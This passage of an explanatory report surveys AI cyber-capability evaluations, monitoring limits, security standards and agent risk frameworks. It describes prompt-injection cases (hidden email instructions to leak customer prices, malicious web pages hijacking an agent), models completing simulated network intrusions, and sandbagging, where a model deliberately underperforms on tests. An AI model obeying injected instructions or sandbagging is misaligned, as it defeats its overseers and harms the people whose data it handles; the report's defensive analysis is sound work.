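so that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. In what Pérez-Acle calls the admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that evidence can confirm every member of $A$.

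The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Rules this strict can exclude many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive tests of tiny computing models, a list that admitted only models without the forbidden operation anywhere in them accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

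This suggests approving a bounded list of uses. The clinic could let its assistant run a few fixed routines for finding, booking and cancelling appointments. Anything else would run only under a monitor that can stop it, or not at all. Monitoring is easier than gatekeeping because it doesn't require prediction. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided that it sees every action and can stop each one in time. A ban on logging in to unapproved servers would therefore stop an agent that had found a password in an old file, whatever the agent was trying to do. It wouldn't stop an agent from writing something harmful in a file it was allowed to edit, because the harm would be in the content rather than the action.

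The wording of rules also matters. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring a visible action, such as obtaining a signed approval before the program changes any record, because people can verify this from a finite log, but can't use any log to prove that a program will "never cause harm". When a rule has to depend on meaning, Amer and colleagues want it to specify a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use, the kind of attacker assumed and who reviews the mistakes. They also want regulators to account for the harm of blocking too much, since a filter might withhold information a defender needs to recognise a vulnerability.

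Finally, revision requires funding. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a check may be valid for one fixed version of a system that modifies itself, but no algorithm can carry it forward across every change. An organisation that updates a model or connects a new tool should likewise expect to test again, and to pay for red teams and recovery between updates.

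A formula from Amer and colleagues can help with the budget. If a share $\alpha$ of requests comes from attackers, a share $\sigma$ of attacks succeeds, and each success costs at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per request is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however accurate the guard is in ordinary use. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a year, one in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $50,000. The clinic's expected loss is then at least $50,000 a year. The success rate is the hardest of these figures to know and has to come from testing.

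## How early can dangerous cyber ability be detected?

A company that ties its safeguards to a model's cyber ability has to measure that ability before it becomes dangerous. The simplest way is to give the model single tasks with known solutions. Many of these tasks come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a small program or website and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove they got in.

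The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, grades cyber tasks by the experience they require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

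Tests of single tasks are easy to repeat and show which skills a model has, but not whether it can combine them. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk for AISI, Ghanem (2025) also criticised them for leaving out most of the monitoring that a real intruder would face. Once a model reaches the maximum score, a test also can't measure any further improvement. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog relaying OpenAI's figures. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training.

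### Measuring ability in hours

A time horizon puts the results of many tasks on one scale. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit. Testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve such as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the same model's 80% horizon is only one hour.

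AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like AISI's, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Human completion time is a rough measure of difficulty for models, because they fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

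In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Horizons grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

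Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI couldn't tell how far above, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Two models are too few to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend.

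A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose 360-fold, from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. The doubling time was 9.8 months over the whole period and 5.7 months since 2024. Two teams using different tasks both found that the doubling time had fallen to roughly five months, which is reassuring. But they used the same method, so any fault in the idea of a time horizon would affect both results.

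### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry an attack from one machine to the next. In The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines, the attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers also record partial progress by grouping the steps into nine milestones, so they can see models getting closer before any model finishes.

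In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, including the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested a little earlier. Ability can therefore jump between versions of a model that share a name, and a company that tests only one version may miss the change.

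Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Both cyber ranges made the task easier for the attacker, who began with access to the network and faced no active defenders.

### The autumn 2026 tests

Models had nearly exhausted the older tests, so AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted weak route for models to find, but this one did not. Models were told only to take administrative control of the research division's systems at a fictional company.

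AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

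*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The share of successful runs went from none with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to all with GPT-6 Astra. This is a bad sign for early warning, because a trigger based on completed attacks would have given no notice. A trigger based on milestones might have given some, if GPT-5.6 Sol had completed part of the attack.

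The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same help. The network was small and had automated protection, but no security team monitoring it, cloud services or real users. Zorz adds that one Windows security feature was off and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The next version will test starting outside and inside the network separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve on it.

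Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported less dramatic results. The model succeeded on 100% of network attack tasks and 100% of tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model, and did not break into any fully hardened target. The evasion score deserves more attention than it has had, because a model attacking a network with a security team would need to evade detection, which Zero Energy did not test.

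### What changes when somebody is defending

A few researchers have included defences in their ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The agents often performed inconsistently across runs, triggered honeypots (decoys that alert defenders) and left other warning signs.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) went further by using AI agents as defenders. In ranges without defenders, attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attackers took over none of the 15 machines in a military scenario. In a company scenario, they took over 45% fewer machines than they did without a defender and needed three times as long. These results are encouraging, but the experiment predates the models that solved Zero Energy, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of those models.

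So results from the ranges can't be used to estimate how likely a defended organisation is to be broken into. They are a better guide to the risk for poorly defended organisations, of which there are many. The attackers in February 2026 got into such organisations through weak passwords. There is also some evidence from outside simulations. When AISI had several frontier models examine a real system, they found a weakness that took five linked steps to exploit, and its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

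### How far behind are open-weight models?

Early detection matters more if dangerous abilities soon spread to open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. AISI measures how far these models lag behind closed ones by matching each new open-weight model to an older closed model with similar performance and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single tasks and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on single tasks but did worse on The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

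Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In July the gap still looked wide by another measure. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But when ability doubles every few months, a model with a much lower score can be only half a year behind.

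Tests of its successor supported this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with its weights following in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos not at all. These differences are too small to rank the two models. Neither solved Zero Energy. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each success cost about $42. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

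### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a safeguard takes $L$ months to build and measured ability doubles every $d$ months. If $D$ is the dangerous level, the alarm has to go off at a level $A$ that will grow to $D$ in $L$ months:

$$A \times 2^{L/d} = D, \quad \text{so} \quad A = D \times 2^{-L/d}$$

A safeguard that takes a year to put in place needs an alarm set at about 35% of the dangerous level if ability doubles every eight months, and at about 17% if it doubles every 4.7 months. A company that considers an 80% time horizon of 20 hours dangerous would therefore set its alarm at about 7 or 3.4 hours, respectively. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite could have warned of this danger by measuring either alarm level, even though its tasks were too short to measure the 20-hour level itself.

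A company that assumed a doubling time of eight months, when the true figure was 4.7, would have only about seven months between alarm and danger, and would finish the safeguard five months late. If it made the opposite mistake, it would finish about eight months early. Since a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, it is better to assume the faster rate.

A model might pass the alarm level the day after a test, so a company that tests every three months should also add three months to $L$. At the faster rate, this lowers the alarm level from 17% to 11% of the dangerous level.

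Defenders preparing for open-weight models can subtract those models' lag behind closed models from the preparation time they need. If they need 12 months and the lag is five, they have to start seven months before closed models reach the dangerous level. At the faster rate, closed models will be at about 36% of that level when defenders have to start. This only works if the companies keep attackers from using the closed models in the meantime.

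The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already departed from the trend. It also assumes that engineers start work as soon as the alarm goes off and that the tests reveal the model's real ability. Most importantly, it measures harm by task length, which is only a proxy. A 20-hour puzzle may have no practical use, while an attacker with a stolen password can shut down a hospital in minutes. The damage also depends on how many people have access to the model, what an attack costs, and whether the victims have installed security patches. Someone still has to choose $D$, however precisely a company calculates $A$.

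### How far to trust the tests

Scores depend on how much computation the testers allow. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. Two testers using different token limits could therefore disagree by most of a year about when models reached a threshold expressed only in hours.

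AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to make them easier to compare, even though it knows this understates what they can do. Newer models gain the most from larger budgets, so a fixed limit may also understate the growth in ability. Attackers don't have this limit. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, nearly 30 times AISI's limit.

A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AISI trends report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, and that none had yet been seen trying it unprompted. However, the report only covers models released up to October 2025, so it excludes the later ones that broke the trend. Sandbagging would be especially harmful to a warning system because dangerous ability would go undetected. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do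 it, so high scores are easier to interpret than low ones, which may be the result of sandbagging.

GAO reported a lack of widely accepted criteria, which makes all of this harder to settle. AISI reports 80% time horizons, Lyptus reports 50% horizons, and OpenAI uses no number of hours. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports that rating for GPT-6 Astra, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Both may be right, since "hardened" has no agreed definition. Defence is even less well measured. Time horizons track attacking skills, so a shorter doubling time doesn't show whether attackers are pulling ahead of defenders who use the same models.

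One of GAO's policy options is to expand AI testing environments, and automation could help. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that links separate vulnerabilities into multi-step ranges and checks that each attack works. This could be much quicker than spending five months on a single range. But ranges built from known flaws have a planted route, so they can't replace a test like Zero Energy. The project's 5,541 recorded attack attempts could also help someone train a better attacker.

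Regulators can use these measurements before there is a universal standard, but they need to specify the tasks, the success rate, the token budget, the tools, the model version and whether anyone was defending the target. Otherwise, a company could stay under a threshold by giving its model less time.

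## What do security standards ask of organisations that build or use generative AI?

Any organisation that uses generative AI has to decide what the system may read, what it may do and who checks its work. Voluntary standards exist largely to help with these decisions, and many organisations still need that help. Only 47% have introduced security controls specific to generative AI, according to a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite.

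A standard sets out requirements or recommendations that an expert body has agreed on. The standards below are all voluntary, although laws and contracts sometimes make a standard mandatory. They overlap and often use different words for the same thing. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports that security practitioners complained about the inconsistent vocabulary when NIST consulted them.

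### How the main standards work

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) is the broadest of these standards, covering risks to individuals and society as well as to the organisation. It has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers working out what the system is for, whom it could affect and which parts come from outside. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them, which can mean switching the system off. Organisations go back and forth between the functions. For example, if testing reveals that staff put payroll questions to an assistant meant for customer enquiries, the team would have to redo the mapping.

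The framework's Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include confabulation (confident but false output) and information security. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) identifies the profile's main additions as testing before deployment, incident disclosure and records of where content came from. NIST is now revising the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

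Security is only one concern among many in that framework. For security alone, NIST has the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a list of outcomes such as "the organisation keeps an inventory of its software". In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, published a preliminary draft that goes through these outcomes and adds what is different about AI. The draft has three focus areas:

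- Secure covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, along with their suppliers and the data they rely on.
- Defend covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through a flood of alerts to find the serious ones.
- Thwart covers preparing for attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing messages.

Even an organisation that uses no AI needs the third area. The draft assumes that the reader already has a security programme, so it is a poor starting point for a beginner.

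The draft is also far from finished. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it in 144 submissions. Reviewers wanted more on what is special about agents, and some asked what "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" meant. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026, and has since renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile to comply with the September order on terminology. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Before the final version, NIST plans a full public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft.

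NIST's planned control overlays would be more specific. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls used by US federal agencies. An overlay consists of the controls that matter for one kind of system, adapted to that system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with guidance, so a security team could work through one almost like a checklist. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. So far NIST has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. A company that wants to deploy an assistant or an agent now has only the concept paper's short descriptions to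 work from.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets management requirements for organisations. They must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit their own work and correct any problems they find. They must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. It is the only one of these standards with an established certification system. Irigoyen and colleagues describe the certificate as covering an "AI management system". An independent auditor first reviews the organisation's documents, then uses interviews and records to check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

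A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process and follows it, not that any particular product can resist an attack. A company could identify a serious weakness, record it, have a manager accept the risk, and still keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only part of the business, so a customer should ask for its scope and for the list of controls that the company left out.

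The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, dated December 2025, focuses more on the product itself. It is based on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It assigns each requirement to a role, such as the developer of a model or the "system operator" that deploys it, which makes it harder for any of them to leave security to the others. Unlike NIST's profile and overlays, the standard is finished, and it is entirely about security. It is probably the best choice for a company that wants one document to start from today.

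### Lists of attacks

Unlike standards, threat catalogues describe what can go wrong rather than what an organisation should do. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, groups known attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal at each stage and includes real cases. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and also lists "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

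The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues belongs with these catalogues. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 that focuses on attacks on agents, and is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

A company can use a catalogue of threats to find gaps in its own list, but a catalogue sets no requirements to comply with, so the company then turns to a standard to decide how to respond. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* makes this easier by linking 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. A link means that a control is relevant to a vulnerability, but the company still has to test whether the control works on its own system.

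### An email assistant from purchase to retirement

Suppose a wholesaler deploys an assistant that reads the sales mailbox, drafts replies and can send them. A supplier hosts the model, and the wholesaler connects it to the wholesaler's own mail server. Megas and colleagues include filtering, summarising and writing email among the uses that their Secure area covers. The table gives a provision for each step the wholesaler takes. The second column also applies to the Cyber AI Profile, because it keeps the Cybersecurity Framework's codes.

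| Step | AI Risk Management Framework | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern 1.6 | ID.AM-02 | A.4.2 | Principle 5 |
| Threat model | Map 5.1 | ID.RA-03 | Clause 6.1.2 | Principle 3 |
| Limits on permissions | Map 3.5 | PR.AA-05 | A.9.4 | Principle 2 |
| Supplier questions | Govern 6.1 | GV.SC-06 | A.10.3 | Principle 7 |
| Testing | Measure 2.7 | ID.IM-02 | A.6.2.4 | Principle 9 |
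| Monitoring | Measure 2.4 | DE.CM-09 | A.6.2.6 | Principle 12 |
| Incident plan | Manage 4.3 | ID.IM-04 | A.8.4 | Principle 6 |
| Retirement | Govern 1.7 | ID.AM-08 | A.6, in general terms | Principle 13 |

**Inventory.** The wholesaler records the model and its version, the supplier, the software that connects the model to the mail server, the accounts the assistant can use, the data it can reach and the employee responsible for it. The inventory can be hard to complete. NIST reports that participants in its working sessions said they had trouble telling when a product contained AI. The wholesaler might discover a second assistant that arrived with an update to its mail software.

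A **threat model** is a written account of who or what could cause harm, and how. Zhang and colleagues cite the software developer Simon Willison, who identifies three conditions that are dangerous together: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The assistant meets all three, so the wholesaler writes down the case of a stranger who emails the sales address with hidden instructions for the assistant to send back the prices that other customers pay. It also writes down a case with no attacker, in which the assistant confuses two customers with similar names and sends one of them the other's discount. MITRE ATLAS does not include this second kind of case, because it covers only adversaries.

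**Limits on permissions.** Removing any one of Willison's conditions would stop the theft. The assistant has to read strangers' emails to do its job, so the wholesaler restricts the other two. It lets the assistant reply only to people who are already in the conversation. The attacker started the conversation and would still receive the reply, so the wholesaler also limits what the assistant can see. While answering a message, the assistant can access only that conversation and the public price list. The mail server and the database enforce both rules, which therefore hold even if the model follows every instruction in a malicious email.

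Some messages, such as a quote with a negotiated discount, need more than that, and an employee has to approve them. Zhang and colleagues advise human confirmation for outbound communication generally. But if the assistant sends 400 messages a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take more than three hours, and the employee would soon start approving messages without reading them. If only 20 messages need approval, checking them takes ten minutes.

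The assistant also gets its own account instead of using an employee's. Otherwise the logs would not show whether a person or the assistant had sent a message, and the assistant would have every permission the employee had accumulated.

**Supplier questions.** Before signing, the wholesaler asks whether the supplier will use the wholesaler's email for training, which other companies will handle the data, and how quickly the supplier will report a breach. It also asks how much notice it will get before the supplier changes the model, because a new version could invalidate its test results. A small customer may get only standard answers. In that case, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps somewhat if its scope includes the email product.

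The Generative AI Profile names prompt injection among the attacks to test for. The wholesaler tests for it by sending the assistant emails with instructions hidden in the text, signatures and attachments. Using only a fixed set of known attacks would make the assistant look safer than it is, since Zhang and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to their target beat most of 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The wholesaler should therefore also test what happens after an attack succeeds. It can tell a test copy of the assistant to send confidential prices to an outside address, then check that the mail server and the database block the attempt. This is much easier than finding every email that might mislead the model, and the mail server and database have to pass every time.

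**Monitoring.** The software records every message the assistant reads or sends, every request for data and every approval. It raises an alarm if, for example, the assistant suddenly sends far more messages than usual or keeps requesting data it isn't allowed to see. Someone has to check that the alarm works. This check is one of ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The logs contain customers' correspondence, so the wholesaler limits access to them as well.

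The incident plan names the people who may switch the assistant off, including at weekends, and explains how staff will answer email without it. It covers the discount mix-up as well as the theft. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that break an operator's limits without any instruction from the operator or an attacker. They recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. This matters for an email assistant because the malicious message may still be in the mailbox, and the assistant could read it again as soon as it restarts.

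**Retirement.** When the wholesaler replaces the assistant, it closes the assistant's account, cancels its access keys and has the supplier delete stored email. Forgotten accounts are easier for attackers to exploit because nobody is watching them. The Generative AI Profile also includes a less obvious consideration, whether users have become emotionally attached to the system.

A provision supports every step, but the wholesaler had to work out most of the details itself. For instance, PR.AA-05 calls for least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires, but doesn't address the risk that a reply leaks data to the person who sent the email. A less careful competitor could cite nearly all the same provisions for an assistant with much weaker limits, so two companies can follow the same standard and end up with very different levels of security. The planned overlay for generative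 assistants would be useful mainly because it could narrow that difference.

### Do the standards cover agents?

The general standards were of some use for the email assistant, even though it is an agent. But Zhang and colleagues report in their May 2026 survey that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act do not mention agents or autonomous AI systems.

As worded, this is wrong. NIST's framework describes AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", in a passage that Megas and colleagues quote. The AI Act uses almost the same phrase in its own definition, and one of its annexes lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for judging whether it poses a systemic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which does define "AI agent". (The definition covers any automated entity that senses its environment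 and acts to achieve its goals, so a thermostat might qualify.)

Zhang and colleagues are right, though, on the more important point that none of the three has requirements written specifically for generative agents. A company can work out from general principles that its assistant needs limited permissions. It will find much less help if the assistant hands part of a task to a second agent, which then calls a tool on another company's server. The general standards leave the reader to decide, for example, whether the second agent should have the same permissions as the first or fewer, and whose name goes in the log.

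Newer guidance has started to address the risks of AI agents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that defences lagged behind deployment by about six years for SQL injection, four years for internet-connected devices and 14 months for agents. They define the end of the lag differently in each case, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, 14 months is a long time for agents. Anthropic released its first agent for operating a computer in October 2024, and two more major products followed before OWASP published its list of agent risks in December 2025.

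That list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, is another threat catalogue. Some entries extend older risks. "Agent goal hijack", for example, includes prompt injection that changes an agent's goal. Other entries depend on features that a simple chatbot lacks, such as long-term memory. An agent might read a false bank account number in an email, store it and put it on an invoice three weeks later, when nobody is likely to connect the two events. The list also covers failures that spread between agents, people who trust an agent too much, and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended behaviour.

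Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority followed in January 2026 with its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework has four parts: organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. Organisations should also decide which actions require human approval, especially those that are hard to reverse, and check that the approval remains meaningful. This is meant to address problems like that of the wholesaler's employee with 400 messages to approve. The framework is written for managers, so a security engineer would still need more detailed guidance.

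In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines based on an analysis of gaps in existing standards. The initiative has commercial aims as well as protective ones. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that companies may be slow to adopt agents they can't trust or connect to other systems, and it refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Better security could serve both aims, but they may conflict when a security control makes an agent slower or less convenient.

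Most of the initiative's early work has been on identity, meaning how a computer system identifies which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. After reading the public comments, NIST wrote in August that many of the problems "have plagued identity management systems for decades", and advised companies to build on the standards they already have. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. This is sensible groundwork, because companies don't have to wait for a new standard before they give an agent its own account. But a concept paper and some blog posts are a modest result for eight months in which agents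 broke into real systems.

### From capability to risk to control

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework offers more detailed help. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) designed it for a central team that oversees many agents in one organisation, and describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Two of them work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

ARC starts from what an agent can do without a person's involvement, such as run code, make payments or search the internet. Khoo and colleagues prefer this to a list of tools because many tools do the same thing, a single tool can do many things, and new tools appear constantly. ARC lists known risks for each capability and recommended controls for each risk. It also lists risks from an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and from the design of the whole system.

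One of their examples is a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports:

1. The capability is access to the internet.
2. The risk is that a malicious website will contain a prompt injection.
3. The team gives the risk 4 out of 5 for impact, because a hijacked agent could cause many kinds of harm outside the system. It gives it 5 out of 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done this in real cases and need no access to the system.
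4. The company deals with any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so this one needs controls.
5. The recommended controls are to screen incoming text for attacks, to neutralise web content before it enters the prompt, and to use a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages.

Researcher has 38 possible risks. Ten pass the company's thresholds, and these lead to 17 controls. A second hypothetical agent, which writes and deploys web applications, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 pass. That agent can do more damage, but its company also set a lower threshold for likelihood, so the difference between 10 and 25 doesn't measure how much riskier it is.

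The method works well for the email assistant. One of ARC's capabilities is "Official Communication", which means sending messages on behalf of an organisation without human oversight. If an employee approves every message, the assistant no longer has this capability, and the associated risks are removed from the list. The wholesaler can see this while it is still designing the system, when the design is easy to change. But the list would be wrong if the employee approved messages without reading them, because the assistant would still have the capability in practice.

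Combinations of capabilities are harder to handle. Letting an assistant read email is fairly safe if it can't send anything, as is letting it send email if it has no access to secrets. ARC goes through capabilities one at a time, and Khoo and colleagues treat risks from combinations as part of the "residual risk" that the team must assess after applying the controls. The combination is the main danger for the email assistant, so the wholesaler would do better to start with Willison's three conditions and then use ARC to fill in the details.

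The thresholds could also lead a company to ignore a moderately likely disaster while it spends money on a more likely but less serious problem. A risk has to meet both thresholds, which for Researcher are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood therefore needs no controls, while one that scores 3 and 4 does. Multiplying the scores would rank the first risk higher, at 15 against 12. A company can avoid this problem by keeping every risk that scores 5 for impact on the list, however unlikely it seems. Khoo and colleagues have not yet tested whether organisations that use ARC have fewer incidents, and they leave validating its risks and controls to future work.

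## How do AI developers match safeguards to a model's cyber ability?

A company that deploys an agent can restrict its permissions, but it can't change how good the underlying model is at breaking into computers. The developer has far more control over that, and also decides when to release the model and with what protection. The leading developers make these decisions under frontier safety policies, which they write themselves. Under the if-then triggers described earlier, a developer whose tests find a dangerous ability must have certain safeguards in place before it develops the model further or releases it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

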